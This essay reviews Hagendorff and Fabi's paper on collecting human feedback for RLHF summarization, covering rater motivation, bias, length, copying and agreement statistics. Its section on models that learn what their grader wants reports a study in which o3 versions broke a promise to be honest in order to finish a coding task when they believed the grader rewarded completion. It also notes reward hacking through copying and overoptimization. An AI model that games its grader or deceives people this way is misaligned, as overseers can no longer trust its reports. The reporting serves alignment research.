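# Hagendorff and Fabi on collecting human feedback for AI alignment

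## The paper and the training method it examines

*Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2022) is a short paper by Thilo Hagendorff and Sarah Fabi about the people who teach language models what a good summary looks like. Developers pay these people to judge texts a model has written, then use the judgments to train the model further. Hagendorff and Fabi ask what can go wrong with the human part of this process and how researchers could address it. Many of their remedies are routine in experimental psychology, such as practice trials before the real task.

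The paper belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies whether AI systems act in line with human interests and values. A large language model learns by predicting text, and it reproduces the patterns in that text, including harmful ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became the standard way to correct this. Raters judge a sample of outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. The language model then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, so everything it learns about quality at this stage comes from the raters.

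### The authors and the reception of their paper

Hagendorff was at the University of Tübingen when the paper appeared, and had written mostly on AI ethics. He now leads the AI safety research group at Stuttgart. According to the University of Stuttgart's page *Thilo Hagendorff*, he runs experiments on how AI agents behave, including whether they deceive people or resist being shut down. Fabi is a psychologist by training. The University of Tübingen's *Cognitive Modeling* page lists a doctorate in biological psychology, a postdoctoral position in neuro-cognitive modeling, and visiting scholar stays at UC San Diego (the affiliation on the paper) and Stanford. *Beyond Chains of Thought* (2025), a paper Fabi wrote with Hagendorff about reasoning that models do without writing out the steps, gives Fabi's affiliation as "Independent".

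Hagendorff and Fabi have often applied psychology to language models. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, gave OpenAI's models trick questions that psychologists had devised for people. The 2022 paper applies psychology to the raters instead.

The paper is a methods essay with no experiment and no new data. Hagendorff and Fabi imagine a familiar situation in which a team has trained a summarizer with RLHF. A fresh group of raters scores its summaries higher than its earlier ones, so by the usual measure the training has worked. But when the researchers read the summaries themselves, they find them biased or full of mistakes. The first half of the paper covers possible causes, and the second half proposes changes to how a team instructs, selects and checks its raters. Hagendorff and Fabi support their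 argument with two earlier OpenAI studies and research on psychology, summarizing and crowd work. Nobody had tried all the remedies together, so the paper is best read as a set of well-motivated hypotheses.

Hagendorff and Fabi posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on December 22, 2022, under human-computer interaction. The computer science bibliography dblp, in its entry *Thilo Hagendorff*, dates it to 2023, which is why both years appear in citations. As of March 2025, dblp listed it only as a preprint, although two other papers by the pair had been published in journals by then. The arXiv record gives no journal reference either, so it seems the paper never had a journal version.

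The paper seems to have had little uptake. One clear example is a sentence in a long review, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, in which Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) credit Hagendorff and Fabi with a more detailed account of how labeling can fail and with concrete proposals for fixing it. Another paper with the same first author, *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, covers nearly the same ground but does not cite them. In it, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues complain that researchers have worked hard on algorithms that make better use of human feedback but have neglected how it is collected. Many researchers avoid human raters altogether and test their methods on synthetic judgments computed from a known score. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues suspect that the field lacks experience in running user studies. If they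 are right about this neglect, Hagendorff and Fabi had identified a real gap, and the limited response to their paper doesn't mean that others had already filled it.

### How human judgments train a summarizer

Hagendorff and Fabi take their training setup from two OpenAI studies. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues trace the idea behind these studies to work from 2011 on learning from preferences instead of numerical rewards. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, and got summarizers that mostly copied sentences from the source. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used a cleaner version of the procedure, with models of up to 6.7 billion parameters and much closer supervision of their raters.

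The team started with 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a short summary by the person who wrote the post, and first trained a language model to imitate those summaries. But the training objective for imitation does not distinguish an important error, such as an invented fact, from a harmless one, such as an unexpected synonym. It also teaches the model to copy bad summaries along with good ones. So the team then trained the model to produce summaries that people prefer, in three steps that it could repeat.

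A rater reads a post and two summaries of it, and picks the better one. The summaries come from sources including the current model, the starting model and the original human authors. The published dataset holds 64,832 such comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues had shown their raters four candidates at a time, to get more information from each post a rater read. They had also tried asking for scores in early experiments, but found that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when giving an absolute number. Hagendorff and Fabi differ from both studies in speaking of "ratings" throughout and recommending a six-point scale from "very bad" to "very good".

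**Fitting the reward model.** The reward model starts as a copy of the imitation-trained summarizer, with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Given a post and a summary, it returns a score r. The team adjusts it to make this quantity as small as possible, on average, over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(other))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Because the probability depends only on the difference, the team could put the zero point anywhere. They set it at the average score of the human-written summaries.

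If the reward model scores one summary 1.2 and another 0.2, the difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a rater will prefer the first. If the rater does, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater picks the second, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which in the second case brings the two scores closer together. The adjustment is also stronger in that case, because the slope of the loss is 0.73 when the rater contradicts the prediction and 0.27 when the rater confirms it. If the first summary was better and the rater chose the second because they were skimming, that mistake pushes the model in the wrong direction nearly three times as hard as a correct choice would have pushed it in the right one.

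Scattered rating errors do limited damage because correct comparisons outnumber them. If seven in ten raters choose the better of two summaries, the loss is lowest when the reward model scores that summary about 0.85 higher. This difference predicts a 70% chance that a rater will choose it, and the better summary still ranks first. Errors that lean the same way do more damage. If hurried raters regularly favor longer texts, for example, the reward model learns to give longer texts higher scores, and more comparisons from the same raters reinforce that bias.

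**Training the summarizer.** The language model now writes summaries, the reward model scores each finished one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring summaries more likely. The score it maximizes includes a penalty:

R = r − β · log(p(trained) / p(start))

The two p's are the probabilities that the model in training and the starting model assign to the same summary, and β scales the penalty for the difference between them. If the model in training is ten times as likely as the starting model to write the summary that scored 1.2, and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × log 10, or 0.23, and the reward drops to 0.97. If both models are equally likely to write a summary, there is no penalty. The log ratio, averaged over outputs from the model in training, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability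 distribution differs from another.

The penalty keeps the summarizer from settling on one narrow way of writing. More importantly for Hagendorff and Fabi's argument, it keeps the summaries close to the kind the reward model saw in training, where its scores are informative. Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of summarizers against an early reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties, and asked raters to compare the results with the human-written summaries. A little optimization helped, but with more, raters liked the summaries less while the predicted score kept rising. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

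The method worked very well within its limits. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size trained only by imitation. The method took a lot of labor and computing for the time, with thousands of hours of rating and about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning for a larger model trained the same way.

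Hagendorff and Fabi describe the whole process as a way of automating human feedback in order to scale it up. In the 2019 study, Ziegler and colleagues collected about 60,000 human judgments for summarization and then trained the summarizer on 2 million generated outputs, or roughly 33 for every judgment. Scaling feedback this way also multiplies raters' mistakes.

Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by their own judgment, and hired raters to stand in for them because they could not do so many comparisons themselves. Their standard of quality therefore passes from researcher to rater, from rater to reward model, and from reward model to summarizer, and it can be distorted at each step. Most machine learning research deals with the later steps, but Hagendorff and Fabi concentrate on the first.

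### Summarization as a prototype

Hagendorff and Fabi justify this much care over summaries by pointing to what they call the "scalable alignment" problem. Human values can be vague or even unknown, but a language model should still respect them. Summaries are a small case of this. Most people can tell a good summary from a poor one, but few could write down all the criteria they use, and a summarizer has to meet the unwritten ones too.

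This is a slightly unusual use of the term. Stiennon and colleagues speak of scaling human feedback to tasks where people cannot easily evaluate the output, a problem that has more to do with the judge's limits than with a vague standard. Hagendorff and Fabi adopt that meaning in their conclusion, where they write about models more capable than humans. Either problem can occur without the other. A rater may easily see which of two jokes is funnier without being able to say why. Someone may also know exactly what makes a proof correct but be unable to check one.

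Hagendorff and Fabi conclude from the unknown criteria and the feedback loop that summarization can serve as a prototype for alignment problems with language models in general, so their advice on method "hold[s] for other fields of alignment, too". They make this claim in one sentence without further argument, but there is a fair case for it. The three steps above are not specific to summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues expected the method to suit any task in which people can compare samples, from translation to music. Raters who are bored or have misunderstood the instructions will presumably give worse feedback in all of these tasks.

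But summarization is also an unusually forgiving task. In Hagendorff and Fabi's setup the rater always has the original text, so anyone with the time and background can check a suspicious sentence. Stiennon and colleagues similarly say of their own work that errors in a news summary are easy to notice and do little harm, and that deciding what makes a summary good is fairly straightforward. When people disagree about what the model should do, they doubt that researchers' labels should be the standard, and would involve the groups the technology affects.

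In their 2019 study, Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarize text and to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. For the story tasks, 5,000 comparisons were enough, and it made no real difference whether the team collected them all at the start or kept collecting as the model changed. But for summaries of Reddit posts, raters preferred the model trained with continued collection 71% of the time. The tasks needed different ways of gathering feedback even though they shared a method and a labeling company. The general advice to train raters and check their work probably applies to other tasks, but the particular settings probably need testing again for each new one.

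### What human ratings do in training now

RLHF has long been used for more than summaries, and human judgments now enter AI development at more points than Hagendorff and Fabi had to consider. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a paper on safety testing for mental health, gives a recent overview. Developers still fit reward models to human comparisons, but some skip that step by using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, so a careless choice affects the model directly. In Constitutional AI, people write principles and a model uses them to critique and improve its own answers, which shifts much of the human contribution from judging outputs to drafting rules. Human judgments also go into the classifiers that filter unsafe content, the benchmarks that developers use to compare models, and red-teaming,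 in which testers try to provoke bad behavior.

Language models now also do some of the rating, which raises the same design questions. Hagendorff's 2026 publications include a comparison, written with Laurène Vaugrante, of prompt designs and rating scales for models that act as judges.

Where people still do the rating, crowdsourcing is the most common way to collect their feedback for alignment, according to *DxHF* (2025), a paper on an interface that helps raters compare answers. Hagendorff and Fabi had advised against recruiting from crowdsourcing platforms if a team could afford people who write for a living. Reporting has not caught up with their concerns either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* cites a review that found that most methods sections in major RLHF papers left out how often the raters agreed with one another.

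## How errors, bias, length and copying enter the ratings

Hagendorff and Fabi imagine a project in which the new summaries might contain errors, neglect some groups' concerns, run too long or copy the source. They look for the causes mainly in how the raters worked. We can check this explanation against the OpenAI studies, where some results suggest that the cause was instead the reward model or the model that training started from.

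### Missed errors

If raters overlook invented facts, the reward model can learn to treat them as acceptable. Hagendorff and Fabi suspect that raters overlook them because of low motivation, for example when a team pays per summary and raters earn less if they read carefully. They doubt that higher pay would help much, citing a 2011 study of crowdsourcing markets by Rogstadius and colleagues. They would rather tell raters how much their work contributes to alignment research. They would also make the rating interface more appealing, perhaps with music, and monitor response times to find people who skim.

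Piece-rate pay can't explain errors in the two later OpenAI projects. Stiennon and colleagues paid raters by the hour, as did Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, a follow-up that used many of the same raters. Stiennon and colleagues' raters still faced some time pressure, since only those who met a minimum speed in training were kept. Ziegler and colleagues don't report how their labeling company paid its freelancers, but they demanded very fast turnaround. They suspected that some raters saved time by checking whether a summary copied the source, which is quicker than checking whether it was true. This is the closest these studies come to supporting the motivation hypothesis.

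Response times can catch some skimming. Wu and colleagues estimated that raters needed 2.5 minutes to read a passage of about 600 tokens and another 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it, so an answer after 30 seconds would look suspicious. But a rater paid by the hour can leave the page open without reading it. Stiennon and colleagues used a check that is harder to evade. Raters had to write down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the post. This was meant to expose ambiguous wording, but it also made raters read the summaries.

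Stiennon and colleagues also tested whether their reward model could detect errors introduced by swapping the roles of the people in human-written summaries. The larger model scored the original higher 97% of the time. Some of this ability may come from the model's earlier training on ordinary text, so the result doesn't measure how attentive the raters were. None of the three OpenAI teams varied pay, interface or the explanation of the work's purpose while keeping everything else the same. The evidence for appealing to intrinsic motivation therefore comes from crowdsourcing markets, where Hagendorff and Fabi would prefer not to recruit.

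### Raters' backgrounds and biased summaries

People from different backgrounds find different parts of a text relevant. Hagendorff and Fabi infer that raters will favor summaries that keep the parts they care about, and that the summarizer will learn to leave out what matters to people not represented among the raters. They describe the raters in the 2020 study as mostly aged 20 to 29 and either male or female, and conclude that the summaries probably underrepresent information of interest to elderly and nonbinary people.

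The survey by Stiennon and colleagues supports only part of this description. Of the 21 raters who answered, nine (42.9%) were in their twenties, the largest age group but not a majority. The other 12 were between 30 and 59. No respondent was 60 or older or identified as nonbinary, so those gaps did exist among the respondents. But the survey was voluntary and may have missed some raters, since the paper's acknowledgements list 36 contractors by name.

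The survey was also anonymous, so the team couldn't link a rater's age to their choices, and the effect of raters' backgrounds on the summaries is untested. Testing it would require recording demographic data alongside the ratings and comparing how older and younger raters choose between the same two summaries.

Hagendorff and Fabi acknowledge that bias can also come from the source texts, but think raters are the more likely cause when the texts are factual. This is doubtful, because a news article can be accurate and still quote only one side of a dispute. The choice of texts also matters. About two thirds of the Reddit posts in the 2020 dataset were about relationships, and Stiennon and colleagues warned that offensive or biased posts could lead to offensive or biased summaries.

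Hagendorff and Fabi propose telling raters about these biases. The instructions would explain primacy and recency effects, the tendency to remember the beginning and end of a text best. They would also include a rule of proportional representation, under which each group should get about the same share of the summary as of the original. If an article gives 540 words to a landlord and 60 to the tenants, a 40-word summary should give the tenants about four. This rule stops a summary from leaving out the tenants, but it also preserves any imbalance in the article. Hagendorff and Fabi cite no evidence that warning raters about bias changes their ratings.

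Hagendorff and Fabi accept that no team can recruit raters of every ethnicity, gender and age, but they would at least record who the raters are. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) make the more practical suggestion of identifying which characteristics are likely to affect answers to the task and sampling raters accordingly. For summaries of relationship posts, marital status might matter more than nationality. To choose between two filters for a company's question-answering tool, they recruited people who resembled the tool's users in language, education and country.

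### Length

Raters who look for completeness may favor long summaries and overlook how little these compress the text. Hagendorff and Fabi suggest checking whether ratings rise with word count. But a correlation wouldn't prove that the raters were mistaken, since a longer summary has room for more of the story and may be better.

Stiennon and colleagues estimated how much the length of a summary affected raters' preferences. Their human-written summaries ran from 24 to 48 tokens, and their trained models tended to write near the upper limit. They fitted a logistic regression that predicted a rater's choice from which models had written the two summaries and from the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. They then set the logarithm to zero to predict the preference for summaries of equal length. With this correction, raters' preference for the 6.7-billion-parameter model over the human-written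 summaries fell by about 5 percentage points, to about 65%. Length also explained about a third of that model's lead over one trained only by imitation.

The reward model favored longer summaries more strongly than the raters did. In one test, raters edited summaries to improve them, and other raters and the reward model compared each edited version with the original. Both preferred the edited version about 89% of the time when it was longer. When it was shorter, raters preferred it 76.4% of the time and the reward model only 62.6% (an appendix gives 76.2% and 66.0%). In another test, the larger reward model scored a post's title higher when it was written twice than when it was written once in about 42% of cases. Better instructions for raters might reduce this bias, but part of it seems to arise when the reward model generalizes from their choices.

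Hagendorff and Fabi propose adding "condensation" as a criterion, so that raters also judge how well a summary compresses the text. But Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 instructions already asked for summaries that were short and to the point. They listed conciseness fifth of six qualities and told raters to give more weight to those nearer the top. Adding condensation may achieve little unless raters know how much weight to give it relative to coverage.

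An alternative that Hagendorff and Fabi mention has better evidence behind it and is very easy to try. Wu and colleagues asked raters how good a summary was for its length. Raters were told to imagine that a 100-token summary had a budget of 100 tokens and a 200-token summary a budget of 200, and to choose the one that used its budget better. With this wording, length had no significant effect on judged quality. The team didn't test the old wording alongside the new one, and summarizing books differs from summarizing Reddit posts. But many of the raters had worked on the earlier project, so a change of raters is unlikely to explain the result.

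Length still biases newer reward models, though some now penalize long answers instead of favoring them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school math problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (about 480 words). A model unaffected by length should score both correct versions above the wrong answer equally often, but none of the five did. An older model did no better than chance until the correct answer was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, did worse with the padded version.

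*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a similar drawback, citing a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues. Balancing the lengths of answers in the training data and separating length from quality inside the reward model both weakened the link between length and reward. But each method also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favored the longer answer. A condensation criterion could cause the same problem if raters began to favor brevity for its own sake.

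Fein and colleagues had more success by adjusting the reward model after training. They compared its average internal activations for long and short correct answers, treated the difference as a direction representing length, and removed the component along that direction before computing the score. This reduced the length bias without a significant loss of accuracy.

### Copying

The summarizers that Ziegler and colleagues trained purely with reinforcement learning copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. The team had told raters to penalize information that was not in the source, but not to penalize copying. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and when the researchers checked 30 summaries per model from each dataset, 26 of the copying models' Reddit summaries and 29 of their news summaries were accurate. Models that had first learned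 to imitate human summaries copied much less, but only 11 of their Reddit summaries and 20 of their news summaries were accurate.

The raters' habits may also have contributed. They preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human-written summary 97% of the time for Reddit posts and 89% for news. Ziegler and colleagues took this as a sign that raters were not judging the quality the team had in mind.

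For the news articles, Stiennon and colleagues later found that raters who strongly preferred copied text had good reasons. They reviewed 143 comparisons between an article's opening sentences and its human-written summary, including 20 in which a rater had scored the opening at least three points higher. In 13 of the 20, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. On Reddit posts, the 2020 raters gave simple copying low scores.

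Hagendorff and Fabi would detect copying by finding the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Stiennon and colleagues applied this measure to pairs of adjacent words. By their count, 46% of the pairs in summaries from the larger model trained on human feedback matched the source. The figure was 49% for a model of the same size trained only by imitation, so human feedback no longer meant more copying, at least at that size.

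Closer supervision of raters may have helped, but the 2020 summarizers had also learned to imitate human summaries before they learned from feedback. When Ziegler and colleagues trained models in that order, whole-sentence copying fell to 6% on Reddit posts and 30% on news. Much of the copying in their main models therefore seems to come from the model they started with.

### Models that learn what their grader wants

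A summarizer can learn to copy without modeling its raters, because training makes whatever scores well more common. Ziegler and colleagues warned that it is therefore risky to evaluate a model with the same raters who trained it. Those raters may approve of the quirks that the model has learned to exploit.

Recent models may also act on beliefs about what their grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty, while the other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they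 could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents had described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they had described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. During training, the model's behavior came to depend much more on which grader the documents had described.

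The graders in these experiments were automated, so the results don't apply directly to people who rate summaries. But Højmark and colleagues also count a reward model as a grader. If a summarizer learned to aim for high scores from its reward model in this way, it would have an incentive to avoid the errors that raters catch but not the ones they miss.

### The four criteria

Hagendorff and Fabi want raters to consider accuracy, coverage, condensation and fluency, using a guide with sample questions for each. Some guidance of this kind seems useful, since Ziegler and colleagues found that raters often had to choose between summaries with different faults, and that even the researchers struggled to do this consistently. But Hagendorff and Fabi still ask for one overall score and don't specify how to combine the four criteria, so raters have to decide for themselves whether a missing detail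 is worse than a clumsy sentence.

None of the four criteria rules out copying. A sentence taken from the source is accurate and usually fluent, and loses points only if it is wordy. Hagendorff and Fabi would include copied summaries in the practice trials, but the book project's criteria address the problem more directly. Besides coverage, accuracy and coherence, Wu and colleagues asked for abstraction, which means describing larger themes where possible instead of listing events.

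Rating criteria can also encourage longer responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2026 study in which Mahmoud and colleagues examined models trained against scoring rubrics. Criteria that reward the presence of something made up 90.2% of the rubric weight, and longer responses tended to satisfy more of them. Criteria that reward the absence of something showed no such link with length. Coverage rewards presence, so condensation would need enough weight to offset coverage's push toward length.

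Very precise rules can also produce ratings that are consistent but misleading. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who classified violence on television and focused on getting raters to agree. The raters did agree, but the results put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime drama. Ziegler and colleagues suggest asking raters to describe a summary's problems or correct them. Two raters may disagree about which problem is worst but still accept that each has found a real one.

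### Scores or comparisons

Hagendorff and Fabi limit their scale to six points to make answers more consistent, and leave out a midpoint because people tend to overuse it. They don't discuss why the OpenAI teams chose comparisons for training.

Ziegler and colleagues abandoned scores from 1 to 10, which could carry more information than a comparison. They found it hard to tell from the scores how well a rater was doing. If most scores were 7 or 8, for example, a rater could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Scores also drifted during training as raters adjusted to the changing summaries. Stiennon and colleagues cited research on evaluating dialogue systems to support their own use of comparisons.

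Another difficulty is that two good raters may use the same scale differently. Hagendorff and Fabi would normalize the scores to account for raters who "differ by a monotonic transform", which is any change that preserves the order of the scores. They don't name a method. A common one is to subtract a rater's average score and divide by the standard deviation, but this corrects only some of these differences. Here are three raters' scores for the same three summaries, with normalized scores in parentheses:

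| Rater | Summary 1 | Summary 2 | Summary 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (−1.22) | 2 (0) | 3 (1.22) |
| B | 2 (−1.22) | 4 (0) | 6 (1.22) |
| C | 1 (−1.39) | 5 (0.46) | 6 (0.93) |

B's scores are twice A's, and normalizing makes the two sets identical. It would also correct for a rater who added a point to every score. C is more generous to the second summary, which still looks better than average after normalization. All three raters rank the summaries in the same order, so replacing scores with ranks would remove the difference, but it would also discard the distances between scores, which are the extra information that scores provide. Comparisons avoid the problem, because all three raters would choose summary 3 over summary 2.

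Normalization can also hide real differences. If one rater happens to get a worse batch of summaries, subtracting that rater's average makes the batch look ordinary.

Still, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to predict scores directly, and it was about as accurate as one trained on comparisons. Scores can also show that both summaries are poor. Stiennon and colleagues used a seven-point scale to evaluate news summaries because the models' summaries differed too much in length for direct comparison. On Reddit posts, though, their best model got the top overall score 45% of the time, which leaves limited room to measure further improvement. A six-point scale could easily have the same problem.

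A team can also combine the two methods. Stiennon and colleagues had raters compare two summaries by marking on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. Wu and colleagues collected both scores and comparisons.

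## Disagreement among raters and the choice of an expert standard

When a rater scores a summary highly and a researcher thinks it is poor, either of them may be wrong. Hagendorff and Fabi would ask more researchers to rate summaries that several raters have already scored, then compare the levels of agreement between researchers and raters, among researchers, and among raters. If researchers agree with one another but not with the raters, the raters probably need better instructions. Better instructions won't make raters agree with researchers who disagree among themselves.

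### Measuring agreement

Hagendorff and Fabi propose measuring agreement between researchers and raters by the mean squared difference. For each summary, a team subtracts one score from the other and squares the result, then averages over all the summaries. Here are two raters compared with the same researcher:

| | Summary 1 | Summary 2 | Summary 3 | Summary 4 | Mean squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
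| Researcher | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | |
| Rater A | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Rater B | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Rater A always scores one point lower than the researcher but ranks the summaries identically, while Rater B reverses the researcher's ranking. Both have a difference of 1, even though A's comparisons would be ideal for a reward model and B's would be the worst possible. Normalizing the scores first would give A a difference of 0 and B a difference of 4. Hagendorff and Fabi don't say whether the normalization they recommend should come before this calculation.

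The OpenAI teams reported agreement rates instead. To show that researchers don't always agree, Hagendorff and Fabi cite rates of 60% from Ziegler and colleagues and 73% from Stiennon and colleagues. The later team seems to have agreed more, but its task had fewer options. Two people choosing at random among Ziegler and colleagues' four summaries would agree 25% of the time, and with Stiennon and colleagues' two summaries they would agree 50% of the time. A simple correction takes this into account:

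corrected agreement = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the observed agreement rate and c is the rate expected by chance. The result is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. It is 0.47 for the earlier researchers and 0.46 for the later ones, so the level of agreement was about the same for both groups.

The correction is rough. If two people rule out the same two bad summaries and each toss a coin to choose between the other two, they agree half the time. The formula turns this into 0.33, though they have no shared view of which summary is best. Kraus and Kroll recommend statistics such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which make a similar correction but estimate chance agreement from the answers people gave.

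Agreement between raters and researchers improved. For Reddit summaries, Ziegler and colleagues report 46% in their main text, or 0.28 after correction for chance. In their appendix, they report 38%, or 0.17, and list 46% as the agreement between raters. The figures for their sentiment task are swapped in the same way, so they probably copied the main-text numbers from the wrong row. Stiennon and colleagues reported 77%, or 0.54, a large gain over either figure.

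Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters closely, which probably contributed. But they also collected judgments in large batches, without the fast turnaround that had made quality control difficult in 2019. They left out comparisons in which either person was indifferent, and the summaries came from a model trained to imitate human-written ones. Over their full training dataset, they estimated agreement between raters and researchers at 73%, or 0.46. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

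In the book project, agreement also depended on the material. Pairs of raters who had read the whole book agreed nearly 80% of the time about which model-written summary was better. But Wu and colleagues found that when raters judged summaries of other summaries, they agreed less if the source text was less coherent.

### Agreement after discussion

In Stiennon and colleagues' study, researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Hagendorff and Fabi advise caution about such agreement, because people like to agree with their group and may reach a consensus that is no better than their original judgments. They cite Muzafer Sherif's 1936 book *The Psychology of Social Norms*. Sherif showed people a stationary point of light in a dark room, where it seems to move, and asked them how far it had moved. People who gave their estimates aloud in a group converged on a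 shared answer.

Sherif's participants had nothing to check their estimates against, but researchers comparing summaries have the original post, and one of them may point out an invented fact that the others missed. Discussion should therefore help more with accuracy than with matters of taste. A team could test whether discussion had clarified its researchers' standard by having them judge new comparisons separately afterwards. If it had, they should agree more on those as well.

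The objection barely weakens the 2020 study, whose main comparison uses the 73% figure. It is a bigger problem for Hagendorff and Fabi's own plan, which requires selected experts to reach a certain level of agreement before their ratings count as the baseline. They don't specify that level or explain how to keep the experts from reaching it through conformity.

### The expert baseline and the checks that use it

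Hagendorff and Fabi would have handpicked experts set the standard. For technical texts, these would be researchers in the field, and for general texts, language experts. They would go through the same training as the raters. A team would then use their ratings to train raters, check their work and decide whose data to exclude. Stiennon and colleagues had already done much of this, with their own judgments as the standard:

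| | Hagendorff and Fabi's proposal | Stiennon and colleagues' practice |
|---|---|---|
| Before rating | At least ten practice trials rated adequately, with feedback after each | Paid training, with immediate feedback on some comparisons and a minimum level of agreement and speed |
| During rating | Occasional pre-rated summaries, with feedback | 10–20% of questions from a shared pool, and occasional comparison with researchers |
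| Raters who deviate | Exclude their data from training | Fire the lowest performers |

Hagendorff and Fabi add deliberately tricky practice summaries, such as wordy, copied or biased ones. They also expect practice to keep raters' standards from shifting later. Stiennon and colleagues monitored such shifts by repeatedly asking raters to compare the same two kinds of summary, and found that the raters' preferences stayed fairly stable.

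In the 2019 study, the labeling company, Scale AI, mixed test questions into the work and filtered out freelancers who did badly on them. The expected answers came mainly from a small group of the company's trusted raters, on items where several of them agreed. A freelancer could meet this standard by sharing the trusted raters' view of a good summary, even if the researchers had a different one in mind.

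In the entry test for raters, Hagendorff and Fabi would accept a practice rating within one point of the expert's on their six-point scale. If the expert scores are evenly spread, 16 of the 36 possible pairs of scores are that close, so someone guessing at random passes a trial 44% of the time. The chance of passing ten in a row is about 1 in 3,300. But they ask only for "at least 10 trials" rated adequately, which may mean ten in total. In that case, a guesser needs about 23 trials on average, and someone who always answers "ok" needs about 20.

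Requiring ten in a row would be too harsh, though. A good rater who is within one point 90% of the time would manage it on the first attempt only 35% of the time. Requiring ten out of twelve would admit 89% of such raters and fewer than 1% of guessers. Rater B from the example above would pass every version of the test, despite always preferring the wrong summary, because B is always exactly one point away from the researcher.

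*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) describes an entry test in which candidates scored 20 summaries that experts had already scored. To pass, candidates needed a correlation of at least 0.65 with the experts' scores on every dimension of quality, and 167 of 787 did. The team then checked agreement after every 20 completed samples and sent reminders about the standard when agreement was too low. The entry test would admit rater A, whose correlation with the researcher is 1, and reject rater B, whose correlation is −1.

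Another test, from *Needle in a Haystack* (2022), required workers to restate the instructions in their own words before rating summaries. They could continue only if they passed an attention check and made at most one mistake on each dimension, measured against the researchers' ratings.

Stiennon and colleagues found that excluding data from raters who agreed less with the researchers did not improve their reward model, and that raters' less confident answers were worth keeping. A rater who agrees with the researchers 65% of the time still provides some information, and the team had already turned away or fired the weakest raters. Exclusion might help more in a project with no entry test, or when a rater's errors are all in the same direction.

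Where Stiennon and colleagues had enough repeated comparisons, taking the majority choice of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If each rater independently had a 72% chance of matching the researchers on every comparison, the majority would have matched them 81% of the time. The smaller gain suggests that raters tend to disagree with the researchers on the same comparisons, either because these are harder or because the raters share a different view.

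The team usually collected one answer per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons. It estimated that doubling the training data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%. Covering a third as many comparisons would therefore lower accuracy by about 1.7%, and the team didn't test whether more reliable answers would make up for that loss.

### Recruiting skilled raters

Hagendorff and Fabi would rather have a few well-chosen raters who each judge many summaries than a large crowd. They suggest people who are good at language and writing, such as "employees of media departments, similar to Wu et al. (2021)". But Wu and colleagues don't mention media departments when they describe their raters. They used many of the raters that Stiennon and colleagues had recruited through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labeling services. All were fluent in English, and most were native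 speakers.

The advice itself has good support. For *LongEval* (2023), a set of guidelines on evaluating long summaries, researchers planted errors in summaries and asked people to detect them. Workers from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk were right 62% of the time, even though all of them had a special qualification and an approval rating above 90%. Upwork freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time. The freelancers also agreed with one another much more, with a kappa of 0.71 against 0.15 for the Mechanical Turk workers. Upwork is an online platform too, so writing experience may matter more than where a team recruits. Hagendorff and Fabi's cheaper option, a language test for crowd workers, could select for some of the same skill.

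### Whose judgment sets the standard

There is often no right answer about what a summary should include, as there is for planted errors. Stiennon and colleagues thought it acceptable for researchers to set the standard for summaries, but would involve affected groups, including as raters, in more contested tasks.

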